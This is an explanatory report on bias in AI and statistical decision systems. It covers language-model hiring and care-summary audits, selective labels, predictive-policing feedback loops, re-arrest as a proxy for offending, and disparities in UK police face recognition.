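Newer models do not reliably favour white men. Gao and colleagues asked 14 models to answer yes or no to calling back applicants for an entry-level job. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo significantly favoured white names. Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and two did so weakly. The other four, including GPT-5.4 mini from March 2026, had no significant gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

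Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models after the first stage. This is plausible, but the study included only one model from 2023, which is too few to show that its generation as a whole favoured white applicants. They regard a preference in either direction as unfair, since a screener that prefers Black names also treats applicants unequally.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no reliable gap between groups in either direction. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and varied only the names. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting between Black and white names was 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.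 Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point rating scale, which may be a small advantage but was not significant after the correction either.

Other audits still find a disadvantage for women. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. They asked five models, including GPT-4o mini and versions of DeepSeek and Llama, to estimate a salary for each version. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by between 1% and 2.8%. When GPT-4o mini acted as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899.

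Part of this gap came from wording, because the male versions contained words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic", in line with how people often describe men and women. In a smaller experiment with 300 résumés, the researchers gave both versions the same descriptions. A man's name, title and pronouns then raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where the researchers could detect this effect, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

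Race and sex can also interact. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 audit in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés, giving women higher scores and Black men lower ones. An average for all women or all Black applicants would partly hide that pattern.

Some employers have a person make the final decision, but this is a weak safeguard if the person trusts the software. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with advice from a simulated model that had racial preferences. Even when the bias was moderate, they followed the model's recommendations up to 90% of the time. A lawsuit is already under way in California against Workday, which supplies screening software.

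### Care records and medicine

Social workers use language models to summarise long case files. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took the records of 617 older people from a London local authority and created a version of each with the person's sex changed. Two models released in 2024 then summarised both versions. Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference between the sexes on any measure. Google's Gemma wrote more about men's physical and mental health problems, used more direct language for men and played down women's needs more often than men's. A social worker who read only Gemma's summary might conclude that a woman needed less help than a man with the same file. The study did not measure the care that people received.

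The systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* found that 15 of 16 published studies reported some gender bias. Many of the models were early ones, and the count includes both biased reference letters and errors in medical tasks, so it is a poor guide to how often a current model would treat patients unequally.

Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gap between names in emergency triage. But their ranking test for triage was less sensitive than the one for hiring, and could have missed a difference of up to 0.23 places in a ranking of four patients.

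### Why the audits disagree

The choice of cue can reverse the result. In a second experiment, Törnberg put names into 211 short biographies and had his 19 models rate whether each person was hireable. On average, the models rated people hireable 3 percentage points more often with Black names than with white ones, and nearly 8 points more often with Arab names. When given introductions in African American Vernacular English, the same models rated people hireable 30 points less often than for the standard version. An auditor who used only names would have concluded that the models slightly favoured Black applicants.

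Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to test for, since anyone can swap two names. His data fit this explanation but do not prove it. The models may also penalise non-standard writing of any kind. Hofmann and colleagues tested this on their older models, using Appalachian English and text full of errors, and found that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against errors could account for the stereotypes.

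The wording of the question also affects whether a test detects bias. A yes-or-no answer hides any preference too weak to change the decision, whereas a salary estimate can reveal a difference of a few hundred dollars. Asking for a comparison may also reveal associations that separate judgements do not. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap in ratings between dialect and standard English was generally larger when the models were given both versions together. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such effect for names in hiring, perhaps because a name is a weaker cue than a whole text in dialect.

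Job adverts can change a model's recommendations even if the applicants stay the same. Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested six small models that anyone can download and run. Adverts with words such as "competitive" lowered the models' recommendations for women, with an effect size of 0.31 on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation). Adverts with words such as "supportive" partly reversed this. The job titles also differed, from "Regional Director" to "Patient Care Coordinator", so stereotypes about occupations may have affected the results as well as the wording. Keita and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks, which found that adding realistic detail to a hiring prompt produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias did not prevent these gaps.

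Models can also often recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them one application under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they usually identified it as a test of bias. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties between names are not evidence that they were hiding a racial preference. A tie is a reasonable answer when applications are otherwise identical, whether or not a model has a preference. To get a usable ranking, the researchers had to spread the names across applications of different quality. In those rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places, about twice the largest effect of any group's names, although the data could not confirm that the true effect of being listed first was larger.

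The same researchers nearly reported a false reversal of their own. When they reworded the instructions, ratings for Black names seemed to fall by about 0.3 points relative to white names. They then noticed that the two groups of names had appeared on different applications in that part of the test. Once they compared names on the same applications, the difference almost disappeared.

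## Records that exist only where someone looked

The college in the earlier example could check its selectors' judgement against exam results only for the students it had admitted. Those results are selective labels, like the lender's repayment records. A welfare office has the same problem, because it finds false claims only among the people it investigates. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists research on selective labels in credit, financial auditing, medical testing, hiring, child welfare and policing.

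Even if every label in such records is correct, the missing ones cause problems because they hide one kind of mistake more than the other. A lender that accepts a bad borrower finds out when the payments stop. If it refuses a good borrower, it never finds out, so the lender learns to correct only the first kind of mistake.

An analyst must also decide how to treat people without a label. Suppose a welfare office has two groups of 1,000 claimants, and 100 people in each group have made a false claim. The office investigates people in group A only after a strong tip-off, but it investigates half of group B, picked effectively at random.

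| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 100 | 100 |
| People investigated | 100 | 500 |
| False claims found | 40 | 50 |
| Found, as a share of people investigated | 40% | 10% |
| Found, as a share of all claimants | 4% | 5% |

Training a model only on investigated cases makes group A look four times as risky as group B, but counting uninvestigated people as honest makes group B look slightly riskier. The true rate is 10% in both groups, and only the random investigations produce that figure. The random tax audits described earlier are useful for the same reason. Where nobody has investigated at random, researchers sometimes use differences in how strict officials are, as in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023).

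Rotterdam used a model until 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. The city had trained it on more than 12,000 past investigations. In 2023, Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, which had obtained the model, reported that it gave higher scores to women, parents and people who spoke little Dutch. It isn't possible to tell from the scores alone whether these people broke the rules more often or whether officials had selected them for investigation in a different way.

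The problem can get worse when an organisation keeps retraining its model on the results of its own decisions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that simple ways of handling the missing labels do not guarantee fair treatment over time. Its method estimates the missing labels and takes into account how uncertain those estimates are. In tests on partly artificial data, the method did about as well as one that had all the true labels.

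### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose a city has two districts, East and West, each with 100 drug offences a month. Victims rarely report them, so the police record only what they find. Each of the city's ten patrols finds five offences a month. Out of habit, commanders send six patrols to East and four to West, which gives 30 records in East and 20 in West.

The commanders then buy a model that allocates patrols based on the previous month's records. The table compares two rules the model might follow. The first divides the patrols in proportion to the records, and the second moves one patrol each month to the district with more records. East comes first in each pair of numbers.

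| Month | Patrols, first rule | Records | Patrols, second rule | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 and 4 | 30 and 20 | 6 and 4 | 30 and 20 |
| 2 | 6 and 4 | 30 and 20 | 7 and 3 | 35 and 15 |
| 3 | 6 and 4 | 30 and 20 | 8 and 2 | 40 and 10 |
| 4 | 6 and 4 | 30 and 20 | 9 and 1 | 45 and 5 |

The first rule preserves the commanders' old habit indefinitely. East has 60% of the records, so it gets 60% of the patrols, which produce 60% of the next records. Under the second rule, East has nine times as many recorded offences as West by the fourth month, although crime has not changed in either district. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the error, because a model that predicted that 60% of next month's records would come from East would be exactly right under the first rule.

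All this assumes that each extra patrol finds as much as the last. If every patrol instead had a 50% chance of noticing each offence, six patrols would notice 98% of the offences in East and four would notice 94% of those in West. East would then have only 51% of the records, and the first rule would divide the patrols almost evenly the next month. The loop is therefore strongest for offences that the police mostly miss, such as drug use.

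### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out where such a loop ends up. They imagined a city with one officer and two districts, A and B, and an urn of coloured balls that stands for the crime records. Red balls represent incidents in A and black balls incidents in B. Each day follows the same steps:

1. Draw a ball at random and send the officer to the district of that colour.
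2. The officer finds an incident with probability λ_A in district A or λ_B in district B.
3. Put the ball back. If the officer found an incident, add another ball of the same colour.

Each district's share of the patrols should match its share of the crime. If the two crime rates are equal, half the balls should end up red. Instead, the red share settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With six red balls and four black ones, the final share averages 60%, and in 95% of runs it falls between 30% and 86%. With 60 red and 40 black, it nearly always ends close to 60%. A longer history of the same lopsided patrols therefore makes the final share more likely to stay close to the wrong starting value.

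Unequal rates have a more extreme result. If the urn holds *a* red balls and *b* black ones, the chance that the next ball added is black is

*b*λ_B / (*a*λ_A + *b*λ_B).

Suppose the officer finds an incident on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. When the urn holds equal numbers of each colour, the probability that the next added ball is black is 52.4%, which is also the share of patrols that B should get. Once 60% of the balls are black, the probability is 62.3%, and at 80% it is 81.5%. The probability always exceeds the current share of black balls, so that share keeps climbing. In the long run, the difference of one percentage point leads the officer to visit only B.

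Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the incidents that officers find. In their urn model, where each ball's colour stands for a district, a find is followed by a second draw, and a ball for the new incident is added only if the second ball has the other colour. The more often the officer visits a district, the more of its incidents this step discards. Suppose the officer finds an incident on 10% of visits to either district, and over 1,000 days goes to A 900 times and to B 100 times. The officer finds 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. Keeping a tenth of A's incidents and nine tenths of B's leaves nine from each. A department could also keep every record and divide each district's count by the chance of a visit there, since 90 / 0.9 and 10 / 0.1 both equal 100. Statisticians use the same weighting for surveys in which some people are more likely to be asked than others.

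The correction assumes that an hour of patrol uncovers crime equally well everywhere. If officers searched more people per hour in A, the extra finds would still look like extra crime. The correction also needs some patrols in every district, because weighting cannot supply records from a place officers never visit.

### Drug crime in Oakland

The best-known simulation with real police data is Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). It used an algorithm published by PredPol, then one of the largest American suppliers of *predictive policing*, software that forecasts where crime will occur or who will be involved. PredPol's algorithm borrows from models of earthquakes and their aftershocks. It divides a city into squares and calculates a crime rate for each square *n* on day *t*:

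λ_n(t) = μ_n + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i)).

Here μ_n is the square's usual rate, and the sum adds a boost for each earlier recorded crime, at time t_i. The parameter θ sets the size of the boost, and ω sets how quickly it fades. The formula contains no information about race, but anything that causes the police to record more crime in a square also raises its forecast.

To test the police records, Lum and Isaac estimated drug use independently by combining a 2011 national health survey with an artificial population that matched Oakland's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. But drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two areas where most residents were non-white and poor. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

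The researchers then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square for extra patrols. Black residents would have experienced these patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups.

This first result contains no feedback, because the researchers assumed that extra patrols would find nothing new. In a second simulation, they increased recorded crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent officers and fed the extra crimes into the next day's forecast. The gap in predicted crime between flagged and unflagged squares grew well beyond the gap in the original data. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows how the feedback loop works, but not how fast it would run in a real department.

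*FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where Lum worked, answers three objections to the study. Critics said that PredPol did not forecast drug crime, but the study chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent check on it, which is hard to find for burglary. They said that PredPol used crime reports rather than arrests, but the study's data included reports that had not led to an arrest. They also said that people do not always take drugs where they live, but about 65% of the incidents concerned possession, and research suggests that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings. This last answer makes the map of drug use plausible, though it could still be wrong for particular streets.

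Isaac's 2018 dissertation, *Human in the Loop*, also cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which PredPol's lobbyist told the San Francisco police that the company did predict drug crime.

Ensign and colleagues tested their correction on the same Oakland data. They paired the district with the most recorded incidents (609) first with the runner-up (379), then with a randomly chosen district (7). Based on estimated drug use, the top district should have received 56.7% of patrols in the first pairing and 61.0% in the second. Without the correction, the urn model eventually sent every patrol there in both pairings. With it, the district's share appeared to settle at the correct value in each pairing. The results of PredPol's own algorithm fluctuated wildly between runs, but with the correction they fluctuated around the correct shares.

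### Reports from victims

PredPol's defenders argue more convincingly that most place-based systems forecast crimes such as burglary and robbery, which victims usually report. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses supply about 80% of crime reports, and police at the scene about 6%. When a householder reports a burglary, it enters the records whether or not a patrol was nearby.

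In the urn model, reports from the public greatly reduce the error but do not remove it. Suppose that reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, and that residents report crime at the true rate everywhere. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, the formula for this mixed urn gives district B 53.6% of the patrols in the long run. The right share is 52.4%, so the runaway has almost disappeared. For the two pairs of Oakland districts, the same formula gives the first district about 60% where the right share is 57%, and 66% where it is 61%.

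However, residents do not report crime at the same rate everywhere. Isaac cites research on American surveys from 1973 to 2005 in which victims reported only 40% of non-lethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes to the police. Non-white victims and men were less likely to report. Research summarised in *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) found that people's willingness to report depends more on whether they see the police as just than on whether they see them as effective. In Milwaukee, residents of minority neighbourhoods made an estimated 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude.

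Policing can also affect reports directly. Isaac describes a study of 26 large American cities in which a 10% increase in officers per head was associated with a 1.54% rise in the rate at which people reported household thefts. The effect is small, but it means victims' reports are not entirely independent of the feedback loop.

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá to examine how unequal reporting affects forecasts. They used survey figures on how often people in each district were victims of crime and how often they reported it to the police. Both a simple moving average and a more elaborate PredPol-type model predicted fewer hot spots in districts with low reporting than the actual crime there warranted. People in a district that distrusts the police may therefore get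 too little protection, whereas the drug arrest records in Oakland could bring a district too many patrols.

Another option is to forecast only crimes that come to light regardless of where the police are. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) reports a field trial in Pittsburgh in which researchers, for this reason, chose patrol areas by predicted homicides, rapes, robberies and aggravated assaults. This weakens the loop, though victims' willingness to report rape or assault can still vary between districts.

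### The Los Angeles trial

Simulations depend on assumptions about how officers behave. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler instead examined arrests during a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop the algorithm being tested.

Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst picked them on the others. The officers did not know which of the two had picked that day's boxes. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

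The ethnic make-up of arrests hardly differed between the two kinds of day. In Southwest division, for example, Black people accounted for 66% of recorded arrests of Black, Latino and white people on the analysts' days and 67% on the algorithm's. Total arrests did not change significantly in any division, but arrests inside the boxes rose on the algorithm's days, from 102 to 208 in Southwest and from 33 to 61 in Foothill. The algorithm's boxes also had more reported crime, and their arrests per reported crime were similar to or lower than those in the analysts' boxes.

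This is good evidence that, in the short run, the algorithm did not make arrests more unequal than the analysts did. But the analysts may also have been biased, and Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the trial can't show whether arrests in Los Angeles were fair to begin with. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. They warn that the result might not hold for a system that, like the one in the Oakland simulation, forecasts arrests or crimes that police find at their own discretion.

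The trial also could not test for a feedback loop, because the two kinds of day alternated within the same divisions and any change in the crime records would have affected the forecasts for both. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that the trial did not examine where patrols become concentrated after long use.

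### Predictive policing in 2025 and 2026

Semsar and colleagues studied Baltimore, where the police have used predictive tools since about 2018. They asked whether such tools are worse than the usual alternative, *hot spot policing*, which sends officers to areas where past crime was densest. Their simulation covered 300 days and eight scenarios, which varied the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents reported any of it. They compared PredPol's algorithm with two maps of crime density, one based on a month of records and one on a longer history.

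Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios. In five scenarios, it also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in average share of officers. All three methods concentrated patrols over time, so returning to hot spot maps would not have removed the loop. Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol amplified bias faster overall and might do worse over a longer period, but the ranking depends on the measure. The racial gap in officers' average share changed fastest under the one-month map in five scenarios.

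The direction of the bias also differed from Oakland's. When the simulation included all types of crime, PredPol and the density maps tended to send a growing share of officers to white neighbourhoods. The researchers recommend testing each city separately. But their simulation treats Baltimore's police records as complete, so crimes missing from them can't count against any of the methods.

Legislators have so far focused on predictions about individuals. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban generally does not cover forecasts about places, such as PredPol's.

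### Re-arrest as a measure of reoffending

Courts in most American states use risk scores to help decide which defendants to release before trial or how to sentence them. A judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but no one has a record of every crime, so developers usually train and test these tools on re-arrest. As *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) explains, re-arrest can be observed only among people a court has released. Even among them, an offence leads to an arrest only if the police learn of it and act.

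Suppose two men each commit ten offences. The police arrest people like the first for one offence in ten and people like the second for one in five, so the first man has one arrest and the second has two. A tool that uses arrest records will rate the second man as a higher risk, and follow-up data will seem to confirm the rating, because he is also more likely to be arrested again.

Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, estimated how large this distortion might be. They calculated scores from four tools for 10,000 people with records in Harris County, Texas. Black people scored higher than white people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest records, by 0.5% to 2.8% of each tool's range. They then used national surveys to estimate how often offences by each group lead to arrest, and divided arrests by that rate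 to get total offences. They assigned the undetected offences to the 10,000 people at random, giving more to those with more arrests. When they compared people with similar numbers of offences, detected or not, the gap grew to between 4.5% and 11%.

The larger gap persisted when the researchers varied their main assumptions. It still depends on national arrest rates that may not fit one Texas county, and on guesses about who committed the undetected offences. The method produced no comparable increase for Hispanic people, but the survey data on them were too limited for a reliable estimate.

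Some researchers try to avoid the problem by testing tools only on re-arrest for violent crime, where police have less discretion. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined this approach in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Arrest rates for murder and rape were similar for Black and white offenders from the same state. For robbery and assault, they were generally higher for white offenders, largely because police made fewer arrests in places with a larger share of Black offenders. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and they exclude crimes that nobody reported.

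For those offences, re-arrest may therefore understate reoffending by Black people, the reverse of the pattern for drugs. The dispute over the COMPAS risk tool is largely about how to compare errors between groups, but both sides used re-arrest to decide which predictions were wrong. Fogliato and colleagues also found that arrest rates vary widely between places and types of offence. They warn that a tool trained on re-arrest could severely underestimate the risk from sex offenders, whose crimes often lead to no arrest.

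## Groups that are scarce in the data

A group can be scarce in the records because it is small, or because whoever collected the data rarely reached it. Even if every record is correct, the model may make more mistakes about that group, because training usually minimises the total number of mistakes across all records.

### Why the average favours the majority

Suppose a clinic has records on 1,000 patients, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, and wants a model to flag those who have a disease. A blood test gives a low, medium or high result. Everyone with a low result is healthy and everyone with a high result is ill, so the model only has to learn what a medium result means. In group A, 300 patients have a medium result and 80% of them are ill. In group B, 30 patients have a medium result and only 20% of them are ill. The test result is the model's only input, so the model must treat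 all medium results alike.

| Rule for medium results | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat as ill | 60 | 24 | 84 |
| Treat as healthy | 240 | 6 | 246 |

Training selects the rule with 84 errors. The model is wrong about 6.7% of group A and 24% of group B, but its overall error rate is only 8.4%. The overall rate is 0.9 × *e*_A + 0.1 × *e*_B, where *e* is each group's own error rate. A one-point improvement for group A therefore lowers the overall rate nine times as much as the same improvement for group B.

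The model would learn the same rule from ten times as many records in the same proportions. Adding patients only from group B would not change the rule until that group had more than 300 medium results. The model would then switch rules and make most of its errors in group A. A better solution is to add an input that captures why the test reads differently in the two groups, or to add group membership itself where the law allows it. The model could then classify patients with medium results as ill only in group A, and would make 66 errors, six of them in group B.

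Scarcity does no harm here if each test result indicates the same chance of illness in both groups. If 80% of group B's medium results also came from ill patients, a model trained only on group A would have the best rule for group B.

Small numbers cause a different problem when a model has to learn a separate pattern for the group. Suppose the clinic adds group membership as an input but has only three group B patients with medium results. There is about a 10% chance that at least two of the three are ill, and the model would then wrongly treat all such patients as ill. With 30 patients, this mistake would be very unlikely. Models with many inputs need more examples, because they divide the same few patients among many combinations of inputs.

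### When more data help

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error rate into three parts:

- *Noise* is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available inputs. More records do not reduce it, but better inputs can.
- *Bias*, in a narrow statistical sense, is the error of a model too simple to fit the group, such as the clinic's single rule for everyone. It calls for a more flexible model.
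- *Variance* is the error that depends on which people happened to be in the training data, as with the three patients. More records from the group reduce it.

The gap between two groups is the difference between their sums. (For yes-or-no predictions the sum needs some corrections, because an unstable model is sometimes right by luck.)

To estimate what more data would achieve, Chen and colleagues train a model on samples of increasing size and fit a curve to each group's error:

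error = α*n*^(−β) + δ.

Here *n* is the number of training records, α and β describe how quickly the error falls, and δ is the level it never gets below. Suppose that for two groups α is 1, β is ½ and δ is 10%. With 10,000 records, a group's error is 11%, and with 100 records it is 20%. Collecting 300 more records for the smaller group would reduce its error to 15%. But if that group's δ were 15%, a gap of five points would remain however many records the developers collected.

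The researchers applied this to three datasets. When they predicted book ratings from review text, the average squared error was 0.358 for female authors and 0.224 for male authors. The fitted curves suggested that more reviews of books by women, the less represented group, could close the gap completely.

A model trained on American census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year missed 44.8% of the women who did and 38.8% of the men. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap between these rates by 40%, but extrapolation suggests that a gap of about four points would remain even with unlimited data. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that finer job categories might help in this group, since "manager" may predict a woman's salary less well than a man's.

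A scarce group does not always have the highest error rate. When the researchers predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate of five ethnic groups, though they made up only 3.4% of the data and white patients made up 70.8%. The gaps between groups also varied by illness. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% depending on the ethnic group, so a hospital might do better to collect more data on cancer patients than to enlarge the whole dataset.

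When Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each group, errors rose for both groups because each model had fewer records and could not learn from the other group's. Their method also assumes that the labels are correct.

### Face recognition since Gender Shades

The best-known example comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In two collections of photographs that researchers used at the time to test such software, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people were lighter-skinned, so a program could score well on average and still often misclassify darker-skinned women.

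These figures are now out of date, and they concern guessing a person's sex, not identifying the person. The study also could not show that scarce training data caused the errors, because the researchers could not inspect the companies' training photographs.

*Face recognition* software compares two photographs and calculates how similar the faces are. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a false positive as incorrectly associating photos of two people. Having too few training photographs of a group could cause such errors if the software learned too few of the details that distinguish the group's members from one another. In 2019, NIST researchers Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka reported that many algorithms produced far more false positives for Asian faces than for white ones, but that some algorithms developed in Asia did not. This is consistent with a shortage of training photographs causing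 the errors, though the developers may have differed in other ways too.

### The British police search

Police in the United Kingdom search about 19 million custody photographs to identify people in images from doorbell cameras, phones and CCTV. Software gives each photograph a similarity score and returns those above a threshold as candidates. According to the government's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test, forces run about 25,000 such searches a month.

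The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports that test, which used 3,914 photographs of 401 volunteers. The laboratory searched for the volunteers among about 180,000 images, nearly all custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. It ran one set of searches with the volunteer's own photograph in the database and another without it. The true positive rate is the share of searches in the first set in which the software found that photograph, and the false positive rate is the share in the second set in which it returned somebody else.

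| Threshold | True positive rate, everyone | False positive rate, white | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

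The same software, without retraining, produced no false positives at a threshold of 0.90 but produced them in most searches for Black women at 0.70. The threshold therefore determines how much of the disparity in the software's errors reaches an investigator. A high threshold also makes the software miss more people, and it missed some groups more often than others. At 0.90, it found 97.9% of Asian volunteers, 91.3% of white volunteers and 86.9% of Black volunteers.

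Ratios between the groups can be misleading. At 0.80 the Black rate is more than 100 times the white rate, and at 0.70 only about four times, although the gap in percentage points is much larger at 0.70. The white rate at 0.80 is 0.04%, with a standard error just as large, which suggests that it comes from a single volunteer. This makes the ratio at 0.80 very imprecise, although the difference between white volunteers and the other two groups is statistically significant.

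Blur and low resolution cannot explain these differences, because the volunteers' photographs were sharp and large. A shortage of Black women among the photographs searched cannot explain them either, because the laboratory had balanced that set. Scarce training data remain a possible cause, but the test did not examine how Cognitec, the developer, had trained the software.

A false positive harms the person whose custody photograph comes up, who is usually from the same group as the person the police are looking for. The harm to each group therefore also depends on how often the police search for its members. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the wrong people at the top of the list. Their share fell to 9% when the laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrest figures, but they accounted for only about 1% of those arrests.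 The true share would also depend on how many Black women are in the police database, which, unlike the laboratory's, is not balanced.

The government's summary does not give the threshold the police use, but says that at that threshold the software finds a match in over 99% of searches where there is one to find. The laboratory's figures imply that this threshold is about 0.80 or lower. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces had persuaded police leaders to reverse a measure against the bias because it produced fewer suspects. The measure was a higher threshold, which had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%, according to Briefly's summary of the story. That fall does not show how many correct matches the police lost, since a higher threshold also removes wrong ones. They may have lost more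 than the laboratory's figures suggest, because images from real investigations are often worse than test images and the laboratory warns that scores change with image quality.

Another algorithm shows a similar threshold effect. Computer Weekly describes the laboratory's earlier test of NeoFace, made by the Japanese company NEC, for live cameras. At thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, Black people had significantly more false positives than Asian or white people. The Metropolitan Police's live system used 0.60 in 2024–25, when, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science office, 2,067 of its 2,077 alerts were correct. (Thresholds for different algorithms are not comparable, so 0.60 here is not laxer than 0.80 in the custody search.)

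According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, the government asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectorate published its report in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, quotes the report as finding that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The report also found that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and needed further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. Some users had also uploaded photographs that were blurred or showed several faces. The government's summary had presented human review as the main safeguard. These findings show that it sometimes failed,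 but they do not establish how often the algorithm's uneven errors led to a wrongful arrest.

Newer software may do better. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* says that the tested version dates from 2020 and that Cognitec has updated it several times since, with improvements that NIST recorded. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announces a replacement that forces can adopt from 2027 and calls it "highly accurate and without bias". The 2025 summary was more careful. It said that the new algorithm can be used at settings with no significant variation between groups, so police would still have to choose such a setting and keep to it.

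### Removing people and changing their labels

Outsiders cannot retrain commercial face recognition software on more or fewer images of Black women to see the effect. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, ran this kind of experiment on public datasets. Each of their eight cases pairs a dataset with a protected attribute, and one of the seven datasets is used twice. Five datasets are tables of personal or local statistics, and two are collections of medical images.

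In one experiment, the researchers removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In another, they kept everyone but changed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's positive labels, such as a high income or a repaid loan, to negative. They tested every model on unaltered data and repeated each experiment ten times.

The table shows the average gap in true positive rates, meaning the advantaged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's. A gap of 0.08 is eight percentage points.

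| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Unaltered | 80% removed | All removed | 20% relabelled | All relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (high income), women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult (high income), unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| COMPAS (no reoffending), Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Crime (low local violence), non-white | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
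| Folktables (employment), non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| German (good credit), people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
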